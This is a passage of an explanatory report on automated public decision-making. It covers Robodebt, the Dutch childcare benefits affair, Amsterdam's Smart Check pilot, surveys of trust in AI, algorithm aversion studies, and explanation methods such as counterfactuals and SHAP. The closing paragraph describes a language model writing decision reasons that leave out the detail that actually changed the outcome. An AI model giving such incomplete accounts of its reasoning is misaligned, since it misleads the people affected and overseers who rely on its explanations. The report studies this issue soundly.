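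Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One of the four was Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that this clears him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. But the anti-corruption inquiry was much narrower than the royal commission. It examined whether six people had behaved corruptly at particular moments, and didn't re-examine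 the scheme as a whole.

Nobody will face prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it didn't have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime, partly because courts can't use key admissions that witnesses made to it. It also made no recommendations, saying the government had already implemented the royal commission's proposals on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

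### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch affair focused mostly on causes other than software. Its report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blames the legislature, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The affair is easier to blame on software than Robodebt is, because it involved a self-learning model. Nature's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do* opens with a government that "used an algorithm to wreak havoc" in parents' lives.

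The childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of what parents spend on formal childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims later. In the early years, these checks could come as much as five years after payment. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it thought the benefits office had to work like a machine to handle so many payments, and that exceptions would disrupt its work.

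Officials then adopted an "all-or-nothing" rule. If they found a defect in a parent's paperwork, or if the parent hadn't paid her full share of the childcare bill, they set the entitlement at zero and reclaimed the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent pays €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Because she is €200 short, the tax authority reclaims the full €10,000.

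If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she couldn't get a payment plan suited to her income. She had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example. If she couldn't, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. The authority refused around two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because it had labelled the parent as acting with intent or gross negligence. Officials often applied this label because a parent was late to report that the childcare had stopped, and in many cases no second official reviewed the decision.

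The pressure to find fraud came from politicians. In 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits through false addresses, and ministers promised to be tougher. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by reducing undue payments. Its managers worked to that target until 2019. A new anti-fraud team targeted childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and officials stopped the benefits of all the parents at an agency before investigating any of them individually. In one project, officials deliberately cut off parents with faulty paperwork to deprive bad agencies of income. The project plan called these people "fraudulent parents", although it also noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets.

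### Nationality and the risk model

The Dutch benefits office's risk-classification model helped decide which applications officials would check by hand. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found three unlawful practices. The benefits office had kept records of Dutch parents' second nationalities, used nationality in the model, and used it when looking for organised fraud. The authority also judged the last two practices discriminatory.

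A foreign parent's entitlement depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, so nationality had some relevance to eligibility. But the data protection authority found that the benefits office could have used less intrusive information in the model, and the office couldn't show that it had needed nationality for any of these purposes. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote to the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and didn't use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete. According to a later Dutch government letter, managers adopted the model's privacy assessment only in March 2021.

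I don't think it would mean much to say what percentage of the harm came from the software, because the causes multiplied one another. A parent's expected loss was roughly the chance that officials checked her file, times the chance that they found a defect, times what a defect cost her. The model affected the chance of a check, and by using nationality it exposed some parents to more checks than others. The chance of finding a defect was high for almost anyone, if the project plan was right that most parents had something wrong in their paperwork. The cost of a defect depended on the all-or-nothing rule and the repayment terms.

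If the tax authority had chosen files at random, the checks would have fallen more evenly, but they would still have ruined parents over small mistakes. If it had kept the model but recovered money in proportion to the mistake, the parent in the example would have owed far less than €10,000. The discrimination would have remained, in the form of unfair suspicion, delays and demands for documents. The model also doesn't explain what happened to the parents whom the anti-fraud team reached through their childcare agency.

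In the Dutch case, it is harder to separate the law's faults from those of the officials who applied it. Parliament passed what the inquiry called a law "hard as nails", but the inquiry also found that the law didn't compel the tax authority to apply it so harshly. Officials had gone to court to have their strict reading confirmed, and judges upheld it for years. In October 2019, the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading by reversing its own earlier rulings, without waiting for a new statute.

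Warnings reached ministers, who mostly thought they concerned isolated cases. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the disproportionate treatment of 232 families from a single investigation. The state secretary who took office that October believed officials had solved the problem or were solving it, and did not begin to doubt that it was isolated until March 2019. Even after he learned how many other families might be affected, he let forced collection continue until parliament pressed him to pause it in November. The cabinet later decided to compensate parents harmed by the fraud hunt or the harsh rules, and the government resigned in 2021. By then officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

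### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The program was meant to select which welfare applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers did by reading them. By the city's own account, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated.

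The city took extensive precautions. The designers chose a type of model that people can inspect and limited it to 15 items, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid items like postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register describes what happened after the model flagged a case. One employee checked whether the case needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

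The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, objected to the project. In response, the city dropped some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the project. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

The city also had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures of fairness for the first version of the model, and which group it treated worse depends on the measure.

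| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. In the fourth, flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

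That choice left a disparity on another measure. These figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, against about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation (15 out of 53) and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones (15 out of 40). No adjustment could equalise both measures while the groups differed in this way. The difference may partly reflect past caseworkers' judgements, since they supplied the labels.

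The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The designers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants. They did the reverse among cases that hadn't deserved it. The gap almost disappeared.

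The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. It tested whether the model flagged groups fairly and whether it picked out problem cases better than caseworkers did. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

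According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably happened because the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of them, a 22 per cent difference would be about three percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten.

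Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But the team couldn't say with confidence that the model didn't discriminate, and the pilot involved real applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each case lacked

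Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so an opaque model can't be the whole explanation for failures like these. A letter setting out the calculation would have helped the packer, who knew when she had been out of work. But the tribunal members who rejected averaging already understood it, and the agency kept using it anyway. Robodebt had no way to use an error found in one case to correct all the others, and its officials had too little reason to look for one. Some of those who knew about the problems misled the people who asked about them.

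A better explanation would have helped the Dutch parent in the example even less. Even if she had learned exactly why the model selected her, she would still have owed €10,000. She could appeal, but until October 2019 the judges applied the same rule as the officials. She had no remedy of the kind reasonable trust requires, because nobody who could reverse the decision would treat a small mistake as minor.

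Amsterdam had much of what the other two lacked, including a readable model, error rates for different groups and a politician willing to stop the project. But its model didn't work better than its caseworkers, and the city had no convincing answer when members of the Participation Council asked whether the program would benefit them. While preparing Smart Check, the city also found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, but it had no plan to address this bias. It has gone back to relying on those caseworkers and has postponed its promised report on their biases several times.

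## How much do people trust automated decisions, and why?

Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to abandon Smart Check about a year before the program assessed any live applications. Its members had studied the plans and raised specific objections. Most people know much less about such programs, but many are also wary of them. How wary they seem depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

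### What people tell pollsters

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, from the University of Melbourne, with funding from the consultancy KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, "How willing are you to trust AI?" Each person was randomly assigned to answer about AI in general or one of three uses. Among those asked about software that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote, the use closest to Dana's situation, 42 per cent were willing to trust AI, 39 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither.

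Across all the uses, 46 per cent were willing and 35 per cent unwilling. The authors report that 54 per cent of people are "wary", a figure that combines the unwilling and the undecided. Counting the undecided with the willing instead would be equally accurate, and would make 65 per cent "not unwilling". These figures are averages across countries, and the share who were willing ranged from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland.

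Far fewer people accept AI when asked about letting it make important decisions. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted AI kept out of it altogether. The participants weren't a random sample, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests, but other American surveys point the same way. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) of 4,073 adults, only 20 per cent were comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages. Of the 1,099 adult citizens YouGov (2026) surveyed, 32 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to "make unbiased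 decisions".

These results are consistent with the Melbourne figures, because someone can be willing to trust AI to help a manager sort applications and still not want it to choose who gets the job. In the Rutgers survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring if it didn't make the final decision.

Trust also depends on whom the program is protecting. Consumer Reports found that 62 per cent of people were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed. Of those who had encountered AI in a fraud alert, 70 per cent felt positive about it. A bank's fraud alert usually treats the customer as the likely victim, whereas the program at Dana's agency treats her as the suspect. I expect she would feel differently about the two, even if the software were identical.

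People have mixed expectations of government use of AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which people rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. Ratings of 6 or more counted as confident. On that measure, 43 per cent were confident that services would be better tailored to individual needs, 42 per cent that costs would fall, 35 per cent that treatment would be fair and unbiased, and 34 per cent that agencies would be open about how they used AI. The most common result, at 35 per cent, was confidence in none of the six. Individuals who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government weren't always more optimistic than others.

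*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes a late-2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents that included a question about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. People could say both that this use of AI was beneficial and that it concerned them. Forty-seven per cent thought it beneficial, while 59 per cent were concerned, up from 44 per cent two years earlier. Concern was higher among Black respondents, at 71 per cent. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits, were more negative about AI in general, even after the researchers allowed for differences in age, education and digital skills.

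Only 18 per cent of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so most were reacting to a short description of a system they had to imagine. Their answers may be a good guide to what people fear, but we can learn little from them about how any particular agency's program works.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have studied whether people are reluctant to rely on automated decisions simply because a computer makes them. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to support opposite answers.

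In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as using application files to predict how well MBA students would do. Participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they forgave those less readily than a person's.

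That choice cost them money, because the bonus depended on accuracy over many forecasts and the model was better on average. Dana, however, has good reason to lose confidence in the program after a single mistake. If it wrongly flags her because her employer paid two months' wages on one day, it will probably do so again the next time he pays late, so she can learn a lot from one error about how it treats claims like hers.

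Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made a numerical estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The advice was the same for everyone, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The measure was how far each participant moved towards the advice. If someone first guesses 70 kilos, hears 80 and settles on 74, she has moved four-tenths of the way:

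$$\frac{74-70}{80-70}=0.4$$

On average, people adjusted their estimates more toward advice they thought came from an algorithm than toward advice they thought came from a person. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who were less accurate because they ignored good advice.

The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, while Dietvorst found aversion in people who had just watched a model get things wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also lists subjective tasks and high-risk decisions among the things that make people more averse.

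Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the typical person's view of the AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of views of the alternative, compared with the 50th if there were no difference. They also found that the size of the effect varied with the topic and with what experimenters called the system, and they argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

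*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they prefer the human. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting sales and dating paintings. Evidence from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants fits this pattern. But a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much tailoring each task needed. The original participants may have judged these differently, especially in older studies, when AI could do much less.

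Better accuracy alone may not win people over to automated benefit decisions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 60 per cent worried that software assessing welfare claims would fail to account for individual differences, and 59 per cent had the same worry about software assessing loans. An agency could prove that its program was more accurate than its officials on average and still not answer that worry. In a parallel case from medicine, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would rely on if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent chose AI alone, and 81 per cent wanted AI and a human together.

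### Winning, losing and being heard

People also care about how a decision is made. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they regard authorities and their procedures as proper, not only because they benefit. This is the central idea of procedural justice. People accept decisions more readily, even ones that go against them, if they could give their side, the decision-maker seemed neutral and they were treated with respect.

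*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that an AI system's good performance doesn't guarantee that people will accept it, because they also ask what right it has to make decisions about them and whether they can challenge those decisions. British opinion is consistent with this. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65 per cent said procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more than giving an explanation.

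These are statements about what people would like. To test whether a fair process makes a refusal easier to accept, a researcher has to separate the effect of the process from the effect of the result. This is hard with real decisions, because a good process also changes who wins. If Dana can send in her payslips before the agency decides, she is more likely to keep her benefit, and she may then praise the process because she kept it. The same problem affects Consumer Reports' finding that 37 per cent of people who had met an automated credit decision felt positive about it and 34 per cent felt negative. Lenders had presumably approved some of them and refused others.

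An experiment can solve this by assigning the process and the result separately. Suppose researchers tell applicants in a mock loan scheme that a program has approved or refused them, and let half of each group comment on their file first. The applicants then rate the fairness of the decision from 1 to 7. These ratings are invented:

| | Could comment | Could not comment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6.0 | 5.5 |
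| Refused | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Here, approval raises the average rating by 2.5 points, and the chance to comment raises it by 1 point. Among people who were refused, the chance to comment raises the average rating by 1.5 points, which is the comparison that tests Tyler's claim. People refused after a fair process are still less satisfied than people approved after a poor one.

In an experiment for *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told online workers about an algorithm that awards a qualification on the platform where they worked. The researchers varied the result each worker received and the description of how the algorithm had been developed and how it treated different groups. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of learning that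 the algorithm was very biased against some groups. A short online exercise has much lower stakes than losing rent money, but the result suggests that satisfied applicants are poor judges of whether a system is fair to everyone else.

Procedural justice also has a danger, because a hearing and a polite letter can make people more willing to accept a wrong decision. An agency could let Dana speak, thank her for her patience and still apply a faulty calculation. A fair procedure also can't settle whether the agency should be using the program at all. Abiri similarly argues that appeal boards can improve how social media companies moderate posts without showing why those companies should have so much power over public speech.

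### What a high trust score leaves out

Even if most claimants said they trusted an agency's program, we would learn little about what people do. In the Melbourne study, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, and levels were similar among employees asked about AI at work. Yet two in three employees said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Officials can likewise follow a program they don't much trust, and Dana has to rely on hers whether or not she says she trusts it.

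The score would be even less useful for judging whether the trust was warranted. The Rutgers researchers asked Americans whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who did fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent. Both parties were judging much the same technology, so its performance alone is unlikely to explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

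Trust can also fall for good reasons. Suppose the agency in the earlier worked example disclosed that only 15 per cent of its flags were correct. Many claimants who had assumed that a flag meant fraud would rightly trust the program less. An agency judged on its trust score would have a reason to withhold that figure.

A trust score is more useful if it can be compared with the program's published error rates over time, since warranted trust would fall when the program made more errors.

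## What can an explanation of an automated decision say?

Few people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey put accuracy ahead of an explanation. But people who ask for an explanation may have quite different questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Suppose Lena applies for a loan from a lender that scores applicants with a simple formula. Everyone starts with 300 points, gains 2 for every €1,000 of yearly income, loses 40 for every missed payment on record and gains 5 for every year at their current address. The lender requires 350. Lena earns €30,000, has one missed payment and has lived at her address for two years:

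$$300+2\times 30-40\times 1+5\times 2=330$$

The lender refuses her because she is 20 points short. She might ask any of these questions:

| Question | What would answer it | In Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about me did you use? | A copy of the data | €30,000, one missed payment, two years |
| What counted most against me? | A feature attribution | The missed payment |
| What would have changed the result? | A counterfactual explanation | No missed payment, or an income of €40,000 |
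| Is the rule sound? | The formula, with evidence and reasons for each item | Why years at an address should count |
| How often is it wrong? | Error rates for people like her | How many such applicants would have repaid |
| Who answers for it? | The name of someone who can change the decision | The lender, even if another firm wrote the formula |

Computer scientists have developed general methods for producing attributions and counterfactuals, even for models that nobody can read. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) complain that most work on explaining AI is hard for lay people to follow, covers only the model's inner workings and gives them no way to change anything. Lay people often never see the explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) mentions a survey which found that organisations often used explanations only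 internally, to find faults in their own models.

### What would have changed the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) did much to popularize counterfactual explanations. It argues that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that none of this requires describing how the model works. For example, a lender can tell an applicant what income would have been enough without revealing a trade secret.

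Lena has several counterfactuals. Without the missed payment she would have scored 370. An income of €40,000 would have brought her to exactly 350, and so would six years at her address, or €35,000 and four years together. To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that reaches the target:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is Lena's file, $x'$ is an altered copy, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the target of 350. The first term is large when the altered file's score is far from the target. The computer searches for the best $x'$, increases $\lambda$ to give that term more weight, and repeats until the score is close enough. The second term measures how much the file has changed:

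$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical applicant is from the middle value of item $k$. Dividing by it puts euros, payments and years on one scale. Using this measure also tends to leave most items unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have no missed payments and half have one, so the deviation is 0.5. Suppose also that the deviation is €8,000 for income and two years for time at an address. Dividing each change by its deviation gives a distance of 2 for removing Lena's missed payment, 2 for four more years at her address, and 1.25 for €10,000 more income. The income change has the smallest distance, so the lender would tell her about that one.

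The search can propose impossible changes. Unless the lender restricts it to whole numbers, it will remove half a missed payment, which gains 20 points at a distance of 1. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. They had coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers until they restricted it to those two values. With a cruder measure of distance, it also returned undergraduate grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

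Even a sensible nearest change may not be much use. Lena can't undo a missed payment, and she is unlikely to get a pay rise of a third, but she could stay where she is for four more years. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts they can change. None of these guarantees approval, since the lender may have changed its formula by the time she applies again.

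### How much each item counted

A feature attribution needs something to compare Lena with. Suppose the average applicant earns €35,000, has half a missed payment and has spent four years at the same address. That gives a score of 370, which is 40 more than Lena's. The difference divides up as follows:

- income: $2\times(30-35)=-10$
- missed payments: $-40\times(1-0.5)=-20$
- address: $5\times(2-4)=-10$

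This is easy because the formula adds the items up. But if the lender takes another 30 points off anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at the address, Lena's score falls to 300, which is 70 below average, and it isn't obvious which item accounts for the extra 30. If we start from the average applicant and change these two items to match Lena's one at a time, the penalty appears with whichever item we change second.

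A solution from game theory, the Shapley value, is to average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a popular attribution method. The share of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all items and $S$ is any group that leaves out $i$. In this example, $f(S)$ is the score of someone with Lena's values for the items in $S$ and average values for the rest. The square brackets hold the difference that item $i$ makes when we add it to that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the items in $S$ come before $i$.

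Lena's missed payment takes off 20 points in the half of the orders where it comes before her address, and 50 in the half where it comes after. Its share is the average, −35. The address gets −25 in the same way, and income still gets −10. The three shares add up to −70.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide a prediction into a sum of contributions that has three properties. The contributions add up to the model's actual output. An absent item has a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an item makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other items are present, its contribution doesn't fall. The drawback is the amount of computation, since three items have eight possible combinations but thirty have more than a billion. Software therefore usually has to estimate the contributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022)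 lists several ways to do this, including sampling some of the combinations and using shortcuts for particular types of model.

Attributions are also easy to misread. Under the original formula, the missed payment has a share of 20 points, but removing it would raise Lena's score by 40. Both figures are correct, because the share is measured against the average applicant, who has half a missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an objection by Grote and Paulo that people need statistical training and knowledge of the subject to interpret such explanations correctly, and that we can't assume lay people have either.

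The explanation also depends on the comparison group. If the lender compared Lena with applicants in a richer town, who average €45,000 in income, half a missed payment and two years at their address, she would score 50 points below them. Income would account for 30 of those points, the missed payment for 20 and the address for none. Her income would then be the main reason for her low score, although neither she nor the formula had changed.

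### What these explanations leave out

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. The attribution and the counterfactuals would be the same, because both methods use the file without checking it. Lena might notice the mistake when she reads that she missed a payment, but she would be relying on the disclosed data, and a letter that mentioned only income wouldn't have helped her.

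Neither method shows whether her address should count. To justify counting it, the lender would need evidence that people who stay at the same address are more likely to repay. It would also need to decide how to treat recent immigrants, who may be good borrowers but can't have lived in the country for long.

An explanation can suggest that a model is faulty. If Lena learned that a higher income would have *lowered* her score, she would rightly be suspicious. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that such evidence shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. The model could still be right about Lena if its error affects only someone slightly richer. She would have a much stronger challenge if she could prove that the lender had the wrong data and that the right data would reverse the result.

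Explanations of the same decision can also conflict. The nearest counterfactual points to Lena's income, while the attribution against the average applicant points to her missed payment. These don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions, but two attributions can also conflict. Suppose the lender's records show whether applicants rent, and Lena does. The formula ignores this, but renters score 20 points below average because they earn less and move more often. If the software fills gaps with overall averages, as in the example above, renting gets no share of Lena's shortfall. Lundberg and Lee's full definition instead uses the average for people who match Lena on the items already included. The expected score then drops once the software includes renting, so renting will generally get some of the shortfall.

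*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested several methods on 13 real and 9 artificial datasets by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations alone. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, SHAP did slightly worse than an older method that plots the average effect of each input. On real data with related inputs, SHAP did best. Some widely used quality measures rated a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one. A lender therefore can't tell which explanation is right just by picking the one with the best score.

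This lets a lender hide the address rule if it would rather not discuss it. It can tell Lena only that €40,000 would have been enough, or compare her with the applicants in the richer town so that her address doesn't appear to be a reason for the refusal. Both letters would be accurate, but neither would mention that six years at her address would have got her the loan.

Wachter and colleagues found a real example of this gap in their law school model. The counterfactuals for black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model used race. The final counterfactuals for white students, from the same model, changed only their entrance exam scores. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is no evidence that race didn't matter.

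An explanation of a model that nobody can read might cite factors the model doesn't use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Since both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, someone could imitate the model quite accurately with a rule based on race and wrongly conclude that the model uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Conversely, a lender whose model did use race could imitate it with income and postcode, and offer those as the explanation.

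### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks important decisions should be made with readable models instead of unreadable ones that need explaining. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would itself be a readable model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether her case is one of them. Lena's formula doesn't have this problem because she can work out her score by hand.

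Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an unreadable model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead built a readable model, which won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on FICO's data. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, yet in data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

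A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get each item wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items, like Lena's.

Rudin has an argument for why good simple models should often exist. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. To find it, a computer can look for the model with the lowest value of

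$$\text{share of cases it gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The computation can be very hard, but better algorithms now solve some practical cases in minutes.

If many models are equally good, some of them may approve Lena. The lender could then show her exactly how its formula produced a refusal, yet have no good reason to prefer that formula to one that would have accepted her. Freiesleben and colleagues think applicants should be told when equally good models give different decisions on their applications.

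Rudin suggests banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder rule seems hard to object to, because an organisation that hasn't tried a readable model can't know what it would lose by using one.

Her critics are not convinced that the loss is always small. *Improving Explanations* (2026) says the trade-off is still disputed, partly because researchers have no objective measure of how readable a model is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that explanations added afterwards are attractive because they work with any model, without giving up accuracy. Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images, where complex models have had their biggest successes.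 But credit scores and benefit checks mostly use data in tables, so her case is strongest for the kind of decision Lena and Dana face.

Whether a model is readable also depends on who is reading it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy, in which supposedly readable models were not necessarily easier to explain than unreadable ones. A model may be unreadable only because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

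Other critics defend approximate explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and we rely on them anyway. A doctor who can predict how a program's output would change with different inputs understands something useful about it, even if her picture of its workings is false. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve people's decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining and testing approximate explanations instead of abandoning them.

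This defence works better for doctors than for loan applicants. Explanations that are usually right may help a doctor over many cases, but Lena needs the one about her case to be right. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models, which suggests that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a sound model.

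Still, a readable model can be a bad one. Anyone could follow Robodebt's arithmetic, and Amsterdam's readable model worked no better than its caseworkers.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write Lena a letter with reasons in it, as the Nevada system does in its draft rulings. Those reasons can leave out a detail that changed the decision, even though they may look like a better explanation than a list of points. The model produces reasons the same way it produces any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before, including her whole file. Any detail in the file can influence which arguments it writes. If the model writes out its reasoning before it decides, that reasoning may well affect the decision and still omit the detail that changed it.

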